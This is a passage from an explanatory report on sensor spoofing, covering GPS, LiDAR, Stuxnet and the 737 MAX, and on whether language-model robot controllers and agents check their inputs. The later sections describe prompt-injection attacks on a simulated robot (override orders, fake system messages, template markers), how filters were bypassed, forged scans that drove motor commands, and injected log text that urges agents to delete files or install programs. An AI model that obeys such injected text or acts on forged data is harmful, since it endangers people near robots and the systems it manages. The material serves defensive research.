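Other defences check whether LiDAR data are physically plausible. CARLO, for example, rejects an object if too many laser points appear to have passed through it. It works well against simple fake cars close ahead, but 92% to 100% of the successful frustum attacks that Hallyburton and colleagues tested still worked with CARLO in place. An attacker can also make CARLO discard a real car by placing false points behind it, so that the laser appears to have passed through the car. This succeeded in more than 40% of cases at 50 metres.

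Shadow-Catcher, which checks for the shadow that a solid object should leave in the laser scan, stopped more frustum attacks, but 58% to 91% still worked against the four fusion detectors. The defence also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt both defences because the original code was not available, so the originals might perform differently.

A more specific remedy for frustum attacks might be to add a second measurement of distance, from radar for example. An attacker would then have to falsify both distances consistently. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test this combination.

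Ordinary sensor fusion has no mathematical guarantee against attack, but certified fusion aims to provide one. Researchers prove that no change to a detector's input within a stated limit can alter its output in a specified way. Unlike a test against known attacks, such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues list certified fusion among the defences but report no figures for how much protection it adds.

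Vehicles can also compare their data. A car beside the road could see that the space behind another car is empty, which would expose a frustum attack aimed at a victim following that car. Vehicles could also compare the positions they compute from satellite signals. If one transmitter sends all the false signals, its distance from a receiver changes only the time the receiver computes, not the position. Two cars 20 metres apart that both lock on to it would therefore compute the same position, and their other sensors could show that they are in different places.

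Shen and colleagues are sceptical of this approach for cars, because the existing method of checking satellite positions across many receivers was designed for aircraft. Zhang and colleagues note that cooperation depends on reliable communication and trust between vehicles. Khan and colleagues list fabricated shared sensor data among the known attacks on cars, so a vehicle that relies on its neighbours may receive false data from one of them.

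## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Most documented cases of false sensor data in the field involve satellite navigation. The earliest well-recorded cases were demonstrations that the vehicles' owners had agreed to.

### Two demonstrations and a disputed capture

In 2012, a University of Texas team gave a drone a false height in a spoofing demonstration for the US Department of Homeland Security, the effect that Shepard and colleagues reported from White Sands. NDU Press (2024) recounts that in June 2013 the same team spoofed the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 213-foot (65-metre) yacht worth $80 million, which changed course in the Mediterranean.

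The team worked from on board the yacht and gradually overpowered the real satellite signals. Being on board removed two of an attacker's hardest problems, matching the signals at the victim's antenna and following the victim as it moves. The test is therefore good evidence of how a ship responds once its receiver is captured, but weaker evidence that a stranger could capture the receiver from another vessel.

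In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone and claimed that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian forces first jammed the drone's control signals, which made it switch to autopilot. According to the engineer, they then sent it false GPS data, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

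The drone that Iran displayed looked largely intact, which is hard to explain if it fell from a great height. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, thought this ruled out an engine or navigation failure, leaving an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system as the possible causes. At least one American source conceded that Iran could have interrupted the data link.

The US government said only that its operators had lost control of a drone. Some officials said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which don't depend on a radio signal. Military GPS also uses encrypted signals, which an outsider can't imitate without the key.

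A lost control link fits the evidence better than a spoofed landing. Using spoofing to land a stealth aircraft intact would have required fine control, which Shepard and colleagues found much harder to achieve than a crash. Neither government has published navigation records that could settle the question.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The first large public case of spoofing at sea came in June 2017. The tanker *Atria* was anchored off the Russian port of Novorossiysk, but its GPS showed it at Gelendzhik Airport, 20 nautical miles away. At least two dozen other ships received the same position, according to NDU Press. The ships were probably not the target, because someone trying to steer them would be unlikely to choose a position that any crew would notice was wrong.

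On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The day before, a British service that relays warnings to merchant ships had received several reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, quotes an analyst at the tracking company Pole Star Global who blamed "GPS jamming" but went on to describe fake signals that the receiver accepted as genuine, which is spoofing.

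Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause and that the source of the signals was unknown. The public evidence for spoofing comes from tracking data, which contain the positions the ship broadcast but not what its officers believed or ordered.

The false position was also easy to notice. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the navigators were disoriented when they saw their ship jump hundreds of miles south and start moving in a new direction. They probably didn't believe the jump, so the ship may have run aground because its crew no longer had a usable position rather than because they steered by the false one. The salvage took more than five weeks.

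### Thirty-one hot spots

The signals that affected the *MSC Antonia* had probably been there for months. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, studied the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast over AIS between late November 2024 and early February 2025. On 21 January 2025, the bulk carrier *Charmous* appeared to jump onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 ships nearby showed the same displacement at overlapping times. False tracks in this area followed the same latitude as the *MSC Antonia*'s, to the fifth decimal place. That is a match to within about a metre, so the same equipment or settings probably produced both. (The paper puts the two events five months apart, but the *Charmous* incident came just under four months before the grounding.)

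To find cases of spoofing, Raymaker and colleagues used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next position. They flagged any report that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were flagged. They then looked for places where episodes on several ships overlapped, because a spoofing transmitter affects every receiver within range, not just one ship as a broken transponder would.

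Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes of possible spoofing on 2,663 ships, fewer than 1% of those studied, and 31 persistent hot spots. They consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 of the hot spots. Incident reports or other outside evidence support 13 of the 22, including those in the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. For the other 9, the only evidence is the pattern of movement. The figures deliberately exclude jamming, because a jammed receiver produces gaps rather than a coherent false track.

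The method seems to raise few false alarms in ordinary traffic. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, it typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships. Captains are also unlikely to have created the hot spots by coordinating false reports, since a typical hot spot involved ships from 30 flag states. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a separate study with a similar two-stage method, also found recurrent patterns in the Baltic and the Black Sea, but warns that some recurring anomalies are not spoofing.

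It is less certain that spoofing caused the new hot spots. In the Gulf of Mexico, almost 200 ships appeared to jump at the same time on 31 December 2024. The peak count is 13 ships under the strict criteria and 1,196 under the loose ones. A hot spot near the Canary Islands also peaked on 31 December, which could mean either spoofing or a shared fault in ships' equipment. Raymaker and colleagues also found the Gulf event in public American data, which makes an error in their commercial data feed unlikely but doesn't rule out a fault on the ships.

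In other respects the total is probably too low. The method misses false shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour and attacks on a single ship. It would also miss a slow drift, however large it became, as long as each new position stayed close to the predicted one and at sea. A successful attack of that kind might leave no trace in the records. The hot spots therefore show how common conspicuous regional spoofing is, but provide almost no evidence about careful attacks on individual ships.

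Some ships also falsify their own AIS broadcasts while their receivers work correctly. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 ships under sanctions that probably did this. One was the tanker *Hyperion*, which reported a position inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. The crew knows where the ship is, so the false data mislead only those who rely on the broadcast.

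### Who sends the signals

AIS data contain the position a receiver calculated, not the radio signal it received, so researchers can't use them to locate the transmitter and usually infer who was responsible from the location and timing of the interference. Near Gaza, for example, ships appeared to jump to Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan when the fighting escalated. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that air defences were spoofing drones and missiles and that the ships were caught in the interference, but they call this a hypothesis.

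Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* dates the spoofing there to at least June 2025, and Raymaker and colleagues found it months earlier. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who led the yacht demonstration, told the magazine he was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible. Measuring the signals can give stronger evidence of their source. In April 2024, researchers at the same university traced false signals to an air base in Israel.

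A country's own GPS tests may also cause false position data. Inside GNSS's *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (2026) describes an event off Los Angeles in which at least seven ships' positions jumped within an hour. In the same event, at least one ship stopped broadcasting for nearly an hour, probably because its receiver had no valid position.

### How much spoofing has increased in aviation

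*Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and other aviation staff, gives a rise from 300 spoofed flights a day to 1,500. This is a 400% increase, but the report gives it as 500%. It is probably the source of the figure in news reports, which often say that spoofing of civil aircraft rose by 500% between January and August 2024. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, attributes that figure to estimates from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

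The percentage also depends heavily on the starting point. The Wall Street Journal (2024), citing data from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services, reported that spoofing rose from a few dozen flights a day in February to more than 1,100 in August. If "a few dozen" means 50 or fewer, that is more than a twentyfold increase.

In *Navigating Turbulence*, Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025) counted flights whose broadcast positions jumped implausibly to false locations that several aircraft had reported. They found between 1,000 and 1,500 spoofed flights a day from about May 2024, but fewer than 500 from about September, mostly because spoofing decreased in the Middle East and the Black Sea region. The number has since risen again, and in 2026 the magazine Practical Boat Owner cited a live map showing more than 1,000 spoofed aircraft a day.

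A different 500% figure comes from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Its director general, quoted in Nigerian NewsDirect (2025), was comparing 2023 with 2024. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) includes IATA figures showing that the number of spoofing reports rose by 375% and the rate per 1,000 flights by 500%.

Some sources also combine spoofing with jamming. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from the association of air traffic control providers, cites OPSGROUP for a rise in "spoofing and jamming" from 300 incidents a day to more than 3,000. OPSGROUP's own count of spoofed flights is half that. The following figures keep the two apart:

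| Source | What it counts | Spoofing | Jamming or lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | Flights per day, early 2024 to August 2024 | 300, rising to about 1,500 | Not included |
| Felux and colleagues | Flights per day, 2024 | 1,000–1,500 at the peak, then under 500 | Mapped separately |
| Faqir | Reports, January 2023 to September 2024 | 10,497 | 25,756 |
| Faqir | Events in recorded flight data, same period | Not identified | 998,073 |

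The lost signals in the last row need not all come from jamming.

Reports from flights capture only a small part of GPS spoofing. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) counts 41,000 spoofed flights in one month in summer 2024, about four times the number of spoofing reports IATA received in 21 months.

### False terrain warnings

Felux and colleagues write that spoofing has very rarely taken airliners far off course, and that most passenger aircraft detect the false GPS position and exclude it when calculating their location. They mention a business jet that reportedly came close to entering Iranian airspace without permission. Smaller aircraft can be more vulnerable because some rely on GPS alone.

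Other systems on the same aircraft may still use the false position. The ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and warns the pilots if they are about to hit the ground. With a false position, it can warn of a mountain that isn't there. In Faqir's data, crews reported 8,896 terrain warnings, and recorded flight data contained 15,023 during cruise, when an airliner is normally far above any mountain. The recorded number rose by 231% over the period. The data don't show what caused each warning, but the increase coincided with the spread of spoofing.

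OPSGROUP calls this the greatest safety concern, partly because the warning system may not recover when the real signal returns. Pilots who hear repeated false warnings may also start to ignore real ones. The effects can persist far outside the affected area. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea, and 10% were still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the ocean.

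Aviation-safety officials told The Wall Street Journal that spoofing had disrupted flights but had not posed major safety risks. However, in OPSGROUP's survey of almost 2,000 crew members, about 70% rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme. The officials were describing the harm so far, whereas the crews' answers may reflect a loss of safety margin that accident statistics don't yet show. Pilots who had experienced spoofing may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

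OPSGROUP found no case of a targeted attack on a civilian aircraft and attributes nearly all the spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts. Airliners and merchant ships also have crews, who can look out of the window, use other instruments or ignore a reading that makes no sense. We therefore can't infer from the number of spoofed flights how often an aircraft without a pilot would have crashed.

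### Drones over Finland and the Baltic states

Military drones come closer to that situation. In 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack targets in Russia strayed into the airspace of Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The Polish news site OKO.press reports that Russian spoofing was probably the cause. According to a British newspaper it quotes, Russia jams the drone's receiver, then sends a stronger false signal when the receiver starts searching for satellites again. Noh and colleagues described the same weakness in the recovery procedures of consumer drones.

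In May 2026, the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator said that Russia had increased the number of antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, from 3 in early 2025 to 36. OKO.press describes them as both jamming equipment and transmitters of false signals, so the increase can't be attributed to spoofing alone. Lithuanian analysts put the antennas' range at up to 450 kilometres.

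Without the drones' flight records, the cause remains an inference. A drone that has only lost its satellite signal can also cross a border by accident, because errors in its inertial sensors accumulate. The Baltic states denied Russia's accusation that they let Ukraine launch drones from their territory, so all sides have a political interest in the explanation.

### Stuxnet

The best-known attack on an industrial plant's readings used Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010. It had spread to the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it reprogrammed the controllers that ran its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

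Ralph Langner, an industrial control specialist who analysed the code, found two attack routines. One recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. The plant's control program kept running, but both it and the operators' screens received the recording instead of the live readings. Control theorists later analysed this method, known as a replay attack.

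The second routine changed the speed of the rotors. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and analysts usually link the loss to these speed changes. The code proves that someone built a replay attack for a real plant, but it is less clear how much the replay contributed to the damage. Iran acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges and never published a full account. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed it.

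Stuxnet required far more access than satellite spoofing. Its designers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get code onto its controllers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automated system acted on false sensor readings that no attacker had caused. The system, called MCAS, was designed to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

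On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

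Pushing the nose down would have been reasonable if the angle had really been so high. But the false reading was not the only cause. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

The two sensors' readings differed by far more than ordinary noise could explain, so even a crude comparison would have exposed the error. Boeing's redesigned software compares the readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor, because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

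The outcome also depended on the crew. The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut power to the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down, and landed safely.

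## Does a language model check the sensor readings it is given?

Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensor readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ too much. A language model that chooses a robot's actions has no such comparison built in. Unless other software checks the readings before they reach the prompt, the only check is whatever the model does while producing its answer.

### What a sentence leaves out

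Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 0.2 metres per second and scans it ten times a second. The last scan put the wall 3.50 metres ahead, so a filter predicts 3.48 metres for the next one. A forged scan then gives 0.30 metres. The residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported distances, is 3.18 metres, and the wall would have to move at more than 110 km/h to cause it. This gives the software a reason to slow down and scan again, though it doesn't prove an attack, because someone could have stepped in front of the robot.

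In the robot that Dorzhiev simulated, the forged scan would reach the language model as a statement that the front sector is close. The same statement would describe a wall that the robot had been approaching steadily for 16 seconds. It also omits which program published the scan and how old the scan is, so an old description reads like a new one.

A filter can use this kind of information to weight sensor readings. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of an adaptive Kalman filter, which estimates each sensor's uncertainty from that sensor's own measurements and gives a sensor less weight if it becomes erratic.

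The filter also keeps a summary of earlier readings. For a single distance, its estimate and variance contain all the information those readings give about the current value, provided the filter's model is right. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language-model agents lack one because they work from a growing text log, and that no amount of reasoning over the text can replace it. This is right about Dorzhiev's labels, which omit the numbers, but too strong for a log that preserves the numbers and their times, since an agent could run a Kalman filter on them.

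Designers of language-model planners often leave the checking of sensor readings to other parts of the system. According to *Tru-POMDP* (2025), methods that combine language models with planning algorithms generally assume that the planner has a complete view of the world. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a language model that controlled two physical robots, and identifies the main difficulty as keeping the robot's beliefs correct despite noisy sensors and outdated state estimates.

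### What general knowledge could add

A language model also has general knowledge that a filter lacks. When the tanker *Atria*'s GPS placed it at an airport, a Kalman filter would have had no rule against ships at airports unless a programmer had added one. A language model's training text contains plenty about both, so the model could recognize that the position was absurd. It could also compare readings that no programmer thought to compare, such as a camera description of an empty corridor and a LiDAR report of obstacles on every side.

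This helps only if the prompt includes both pieces of conflicting information and the model has a way to act on the conflict. Huang and colleagues give another reason for scepticism, writing that language models lack an intrinsic understanding of measurements, sensor data and physics. That is a generalization from a survey, and experimental results are more mixed.

### Text attacks on a simulated robot

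Dorzhiev's study, RIPA, is the most direct test. It attacked a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, through printed text, speech and LiDAR scans.

In the text tests, the robot's task was to drive to zone A, and an attack succeeded if it drove to zone B. A direct override told the robot to ignore its earlier instructions. A fake system message put the new order on a separate line, formatted as if it came from the system. A template attack enclosed the order in markers like those that some models use to set instructions apart. Dorzhiev ran each attack 100 times on each of five models, whose size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, they contain:

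| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct override | Fake system message | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted every direct override but failed every time the order came in a different format. Dorzhiev suspects that their training taught them to react to words such as "ignore", but did not test this. The results show that size doesn't guarantee resistance, but they don't show what does, because the models also differ in family, training and hosting. The attack worked in 61% of DeepSeek's 100 runs, which understates its weakness because 15 runs timed out and were counted as failed attacks. Among the 85 runs that produced an answer, the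 attack worked in 72%.

For the speech tests, Dorzhiev used a synthetic voice and tested only DeepSeek. Speech recognition garbled the template attack, with a word error rate of 92%, yet the attack succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. The transcript lost the order's formatting but kept its meaning. The printed-text tests used computer-generated images, which recognition software read almost perfectly, including one that was blurred. Dorzhiev reports no results for those images beyond a text filter, which blocked all four attacks.

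That filter has two stages. The first searches for suspicious words and patterns. It blocks any message that names both zones and sends other suspicious messages to a separate language model for review. The filter stopped every known attack and blocked none of 20 harmless commands. Disguised attacks got through in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%), all of them from 2 of the 19 disguises tested. One used a synonym missing from the word list, and the other split words with hyphens. The first stage detected neither, so the language model never reviewed those messages.

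### Ninety forged scans

The filter does not protect against false LiDAR data. It checks the user's message, but the LiDAR description goes into the system prompt. Even if the filter checked that description, it would find no suspicious words.

Dorzhiev had a program on the robot's network publish fabricated scans ten times a second, again with DeepSeek as the only model:

| Fabricated scan | Description in the prompt | Response |
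|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m in every direction (baseline) | All eight sectors clear | Move forward |
| 0.3 m in front, 3.5 m elsewhere | Front close, others clear | Turn left |
| 0.3 m in every direction | All eight sectors close | Stop |
| 3.5 m in front, 0.3 m elsewhere | Front clear, others close | Stop |

Each of the three attacks produced the intended response in all 30 runs, an attack success rate of 100%.

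We can learn little from this figure about how well the model reasons. It is sensible to turn away from a close obstacle and to stop when obstacles are on every side. Dorzhiev accepts that the result measures missing checks. The last attack is harder to interpret, because the way ahead was clear. The paper attributes the stop to a "boxed-in rule" in one place and to the model's own heuristic in another. It does not print the system prompt, so we can't tell whether the prompt required the stop.

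The experiment also couldn't have shown that a model had detected the forgery. Stopping is a cautious response to a doubtful scan, so in 60 of the 90 runs the model would have given the same command whether or not it detected the forgery. It had no way to report a doubtful reading, because its answers were limited to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and the control code expected a movement label. According to Dorzhiev, the prompt described the surroundings using data from a single sensor, so the model had nothing to compare that data with.

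The ninety runs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Dorzhiev tested only three false scenes, 30 times each, with the model's random variation turned off as far as the hosting service allowed. The study is a preprint by one author, and there was no live sensor whose readings could conflict with the forged scans. None of the attacks reported a clear path where there was an obstacle, which would be the most dangerous falsification. In the baseline, though, the robot drove forward on an all-clear scan that was also fabricated, which suggests it would do the same in such an attack.

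The study does establish that this design turns a false scene directly into motor commands. Those commands look justified to a monitor and in the logs, and checking them against the raw scan would not help, because the scan is forged too. A false distance looks like any other distance in the log, unlike the strange sentence a text attack leaves. Exposing the false distance takes a record that doesn't depend on the LiDAR, such as camera footage.

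### Raw numbers instead of labels

Putting the numbers themselves in the prompt would preserve more detail, but a model may not use them. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested four open models of 4 to 35 billion parameters on 252 conflicts between sensor data and a person's statement, with the sensor right in every case. In one conflict, motion data indicate that the user is walking, but the user says they are sitting.

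When the sensor data were raw motion statistics, such as an average acceleration of 0.2801, the models chose the sensor's answer in at most 1.6% of cases and the user's in at least 90%. With smart-home logs that named rooms, they chose the sensor's answer in 8% to 38% of cases. With labelled health readings, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65, three of the four models chose the sensor's answer more often than the user's. All four also frequently chose an answer that neither supported.

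Zhang, Qin and Chen traced the difference inside the models. Raw numbers changed a model's internal state, but mostly in directions that had no effect on the answer. When the researchers pushed the state in a direction calculated to favour the answer the sensor data supported, 80% of the wrong answers became right. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected none. Rewriting the numbers as a description raised one model's accuracy only from 4.0% to 15.5%.

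The test was harsh because it took the model's first output token as the answer, which left no room for reasoning. A person shown fourteen motion statistics would probably also believe the wearer. The test also didn't measure whether models detect false readings, since none of the readings were false. But a model can't catch a false statement from another source using readings that don't influence its answer, so adding sensor readings to a prompt doesn't ensure that the model will check other information against them.

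### Models that work from camera images

The same problem affects vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested them on 1,261 questions about driving scenes. When the researchers degraded the images, human accuracy fell considerably, but most models' scores hardly changed. These stable scores don't necessarily show robustness, because the models could also produce plausible answers from the question alone, without any image.

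*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) finds that current vision-language models still often give plausible driving answers without consistently basing them on the image. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen and Mammen (2026) tested five models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, and found that degraded images affected accuracy and confidence differently depending on the model, the dataset and the number of camera views.

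Testing whether a model has enough information is more reliable than asking it. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models often claimed that a partial camera view was enough to answer a driving question, even though their answer changed when they received the other views.

Researchers have also tested models on contradictory inputs. *C³PO* (2026) combines video, audio, images and text that disagree, and reports a large performance gap between people and leading models such as Gemini-3.1-Pro. *CLASH* (2025) tests whether models spontaneously detect a conflict between an image and its caption. Commercial and open models differed widely, and training on examples of such conflicts improved detection considerably. Some of the weakness may therefore come from how developers have trained models rather than from a fixed limit.

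Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a single trained network that turns images and an instruction into movements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) defines the model's inputs as camera images, the instruction and the robot's proprioceptive state (its measurement of its own position and posture). The definition includes no input for how reliable each measurement is.

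A model that controls a robot could, in principle, compare the measured position of the robot's hand with the camera image. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) suggests that several models barely use the measured position. Its harshest test added 5 centimetres of noise to the position and 8 degrees to the orientation. The first action of the model π0.5 changed by 0.019, no more than its ordinary random variation. The first action of X-VLA, which depends on the measured position to set its targets, changed by 0.436, and its success rate fell by about 20 percentage points. X-VLA followed the false position, and π0.5 was hard to mislead because the position hardly affected it, so neither result is evidence that the model checked the position against the image.

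Camera images have far more influence, including parts unrelated to the task. In *VLAGuard* (2026), the OpenVLA model failed 23% of simulated tasks normally, 50% with a random patch in view and 100% with a patch designed to mislead it. A newer version failed 3% of tasks normally and 20% with the random patch. These patches are adversarial perturbations, not spoofing, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes spoofing research on these robots called Phantom Menace, which injects physical signals such as light patterns into the cameras.

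*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) examines a drone planner that learned to fly by trial and error and is not a language model. The attacker may use only false positions that the autopilot's spoofing detector would accept. A limited search of preprints found no comparable test of a language-model drone planner, and no test of any current frontier model on falsified sensor readings.

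### Agents that flag a false result and use it anyway

The closest evidence on recent commercial models comes from software agents whose tools return wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered the answers these tools returned.

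When the false answer was plausible, the models repeated it on average in 68% of search cases, 40% of summaries and 36% of calculations. Some of this is reasonable, because a search is meant to supply what the model doesn't know. But on questions the models had answered correctly without a tool, the rates were still 56%, 27% and 34%. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted plausible false answers about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

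General knowledge did help the models reject absurd answers. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the 14 models adopted it in only 13% of cases. A language model might therefore reject a reading that places a ship at an airport, but an attacker who can choose the false value will usually choose a plausible one.

Even when a model detects a conflict, it may still use the false value. Two of the Qwen models write out their reasoning in full. In the calculation runs where they gave the false result, this reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, and it included the correct number in 73% and 64%, respectively. Across all 14 models, only 4% of the final answers that repeated a false search or calculation result included a warning to the user. If a robot's control code reads only a movement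 label, doubts in the model's reasoning would not slow the robot down.

Yang and colleagues also attached reliability scores to the search results and told six models to consider them. The models adopted false answers 75.4% of the time without a score, 73.7% with a score of 0.95 and 71.5% with a score of 0.10. A Kalman filter would give almost no weight to a source that unreliable. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the adoption of false answers from 40% to 30% for calculations and from 75% to 70% for searches.

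A model's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes 1,920 trials in which six models carried out multi-step tasks. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when nothing was wrong. A report was therefore only 2.2 times as likely with a plausible wrong value as with a correct one. If a value had a 1% chance of being wrong in this way, a report would raise that chance to just over 2% by Bayes' rule.

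Agents seem less likely to state wrong answers as fact when they can reason step by step. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs, and between 6% and 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was highest, at up to 38%, when the faulty tools returned partial data. When tools refused access outright, agents more often admitted failure. Preventing the agents from reasoning step by step raised the rate of confident wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points. Dorzhiev's limit of 50 tokens may have had a similar effect.

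Partial checks can create unjustified confidence. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent had to verify records that contained implausible locations. The agent, Gemini 3 Flash, called a tool that checked only the times, then reported that the timestamps fully aligned and raised no concern about the locations.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive misleading tool results with the same agents receiving none. Persistent false results could leave an agent worse off than if it had no tool. Spoofing and jamming differ in a similar way, since an agent without data at least has a reason to fall back on something else.

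A robot's language model is less able to check its inputs than most of these agents. The models that Yang and colleagues tested could often recall the right answer or work it out. Training text doesn't include whether there is a box in front of the robot today, so the robot's model can only check a reading against another sensor or an earlier reading.

### Language models as fault detectors

Language models do better when their only task is to find faults and they have the measurements. In *Onnes* (2026), a panel of language-model agents looked for faults in a simulated cooling system for quantum computers. Without any training examples, the panel scored 0.979 at detecting faults, against 0.997 for a conventional model trained on such data. It was worse at naming the fault and never correctly identified a helium leak, although an enhanced version corrected this. Analysing each window of data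 took about 88 seconds, long enough for a LiDAR scanning ten times a second to complete 880 scans.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) tested the model Qwen3 on telemetry from one event on a real satellite. In July 2022, a faulty gyroscope misled the satellite's attitude control, which eventually damaged its structure. Qwen3 detected the start of the fault but also raised two earlier false alarms, which disappeared when the researchers included a few examples in the prompt. In the industrial tests of *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), most language models did no better than simple statistical rules at detecting anomalies, and some did worse.

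These results suggest that a language model could plausibly serve as a slow second check on telemetry, but they cover faults, which nobody had designed to look normal. A false drift can be slow enough to escape even the best statistical test, as with the buoy. Knowledge of buoys would not help detect it, because a buoy can really drift that far.

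## What changes when sensor data or telemetry can carry words?

A false position can mislead a system only about where something is. Any harmful action that follows is one its planner would choose in some situation, such as flying west to correct an apparent drift. Text can also introduce an action that the designers never considered. If an error message on the parcel shop's website includes advice to install a program, an agent with command-line access might install it.

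A language model receives the developer's rules, the engineer's request and the log lines as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to, so it can still follow an order that appears in a log line.

### Instructions, false facts and false diagnoses

Suppose the shop's website is returning errors, and an attacker can get text into its log. The attacker could try a prompt injection, such as an order to drop the current task and delete a file. They could instead use state poisoning and write a false fact, such as that a database is full, leaving the agent to decide what to do. Or they could write a false diagnosis, blaming the errors on the wrong cause and recommending a remedy that would harm the site.

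Many researchers also call false diagnoses prompt injection, because the attacker has chosen in advance what the agent should do. But a false diagnosis doesn't have to contain an order, and agents that reject orders often accept false diagnoses.

False facts alone can do considerable damage. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), agents built on a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of 118 data tasks, depending on the agent framework, when their tools returned correct results. When the researchers corrupted the results, the agents completed 59% to 67%. However, an attacker who supplies only a false fact has to predict what the agent will do with it. A false diagnosis reduces that uncertainty because it includes the action to take.

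### From a failed request to a harmful repair

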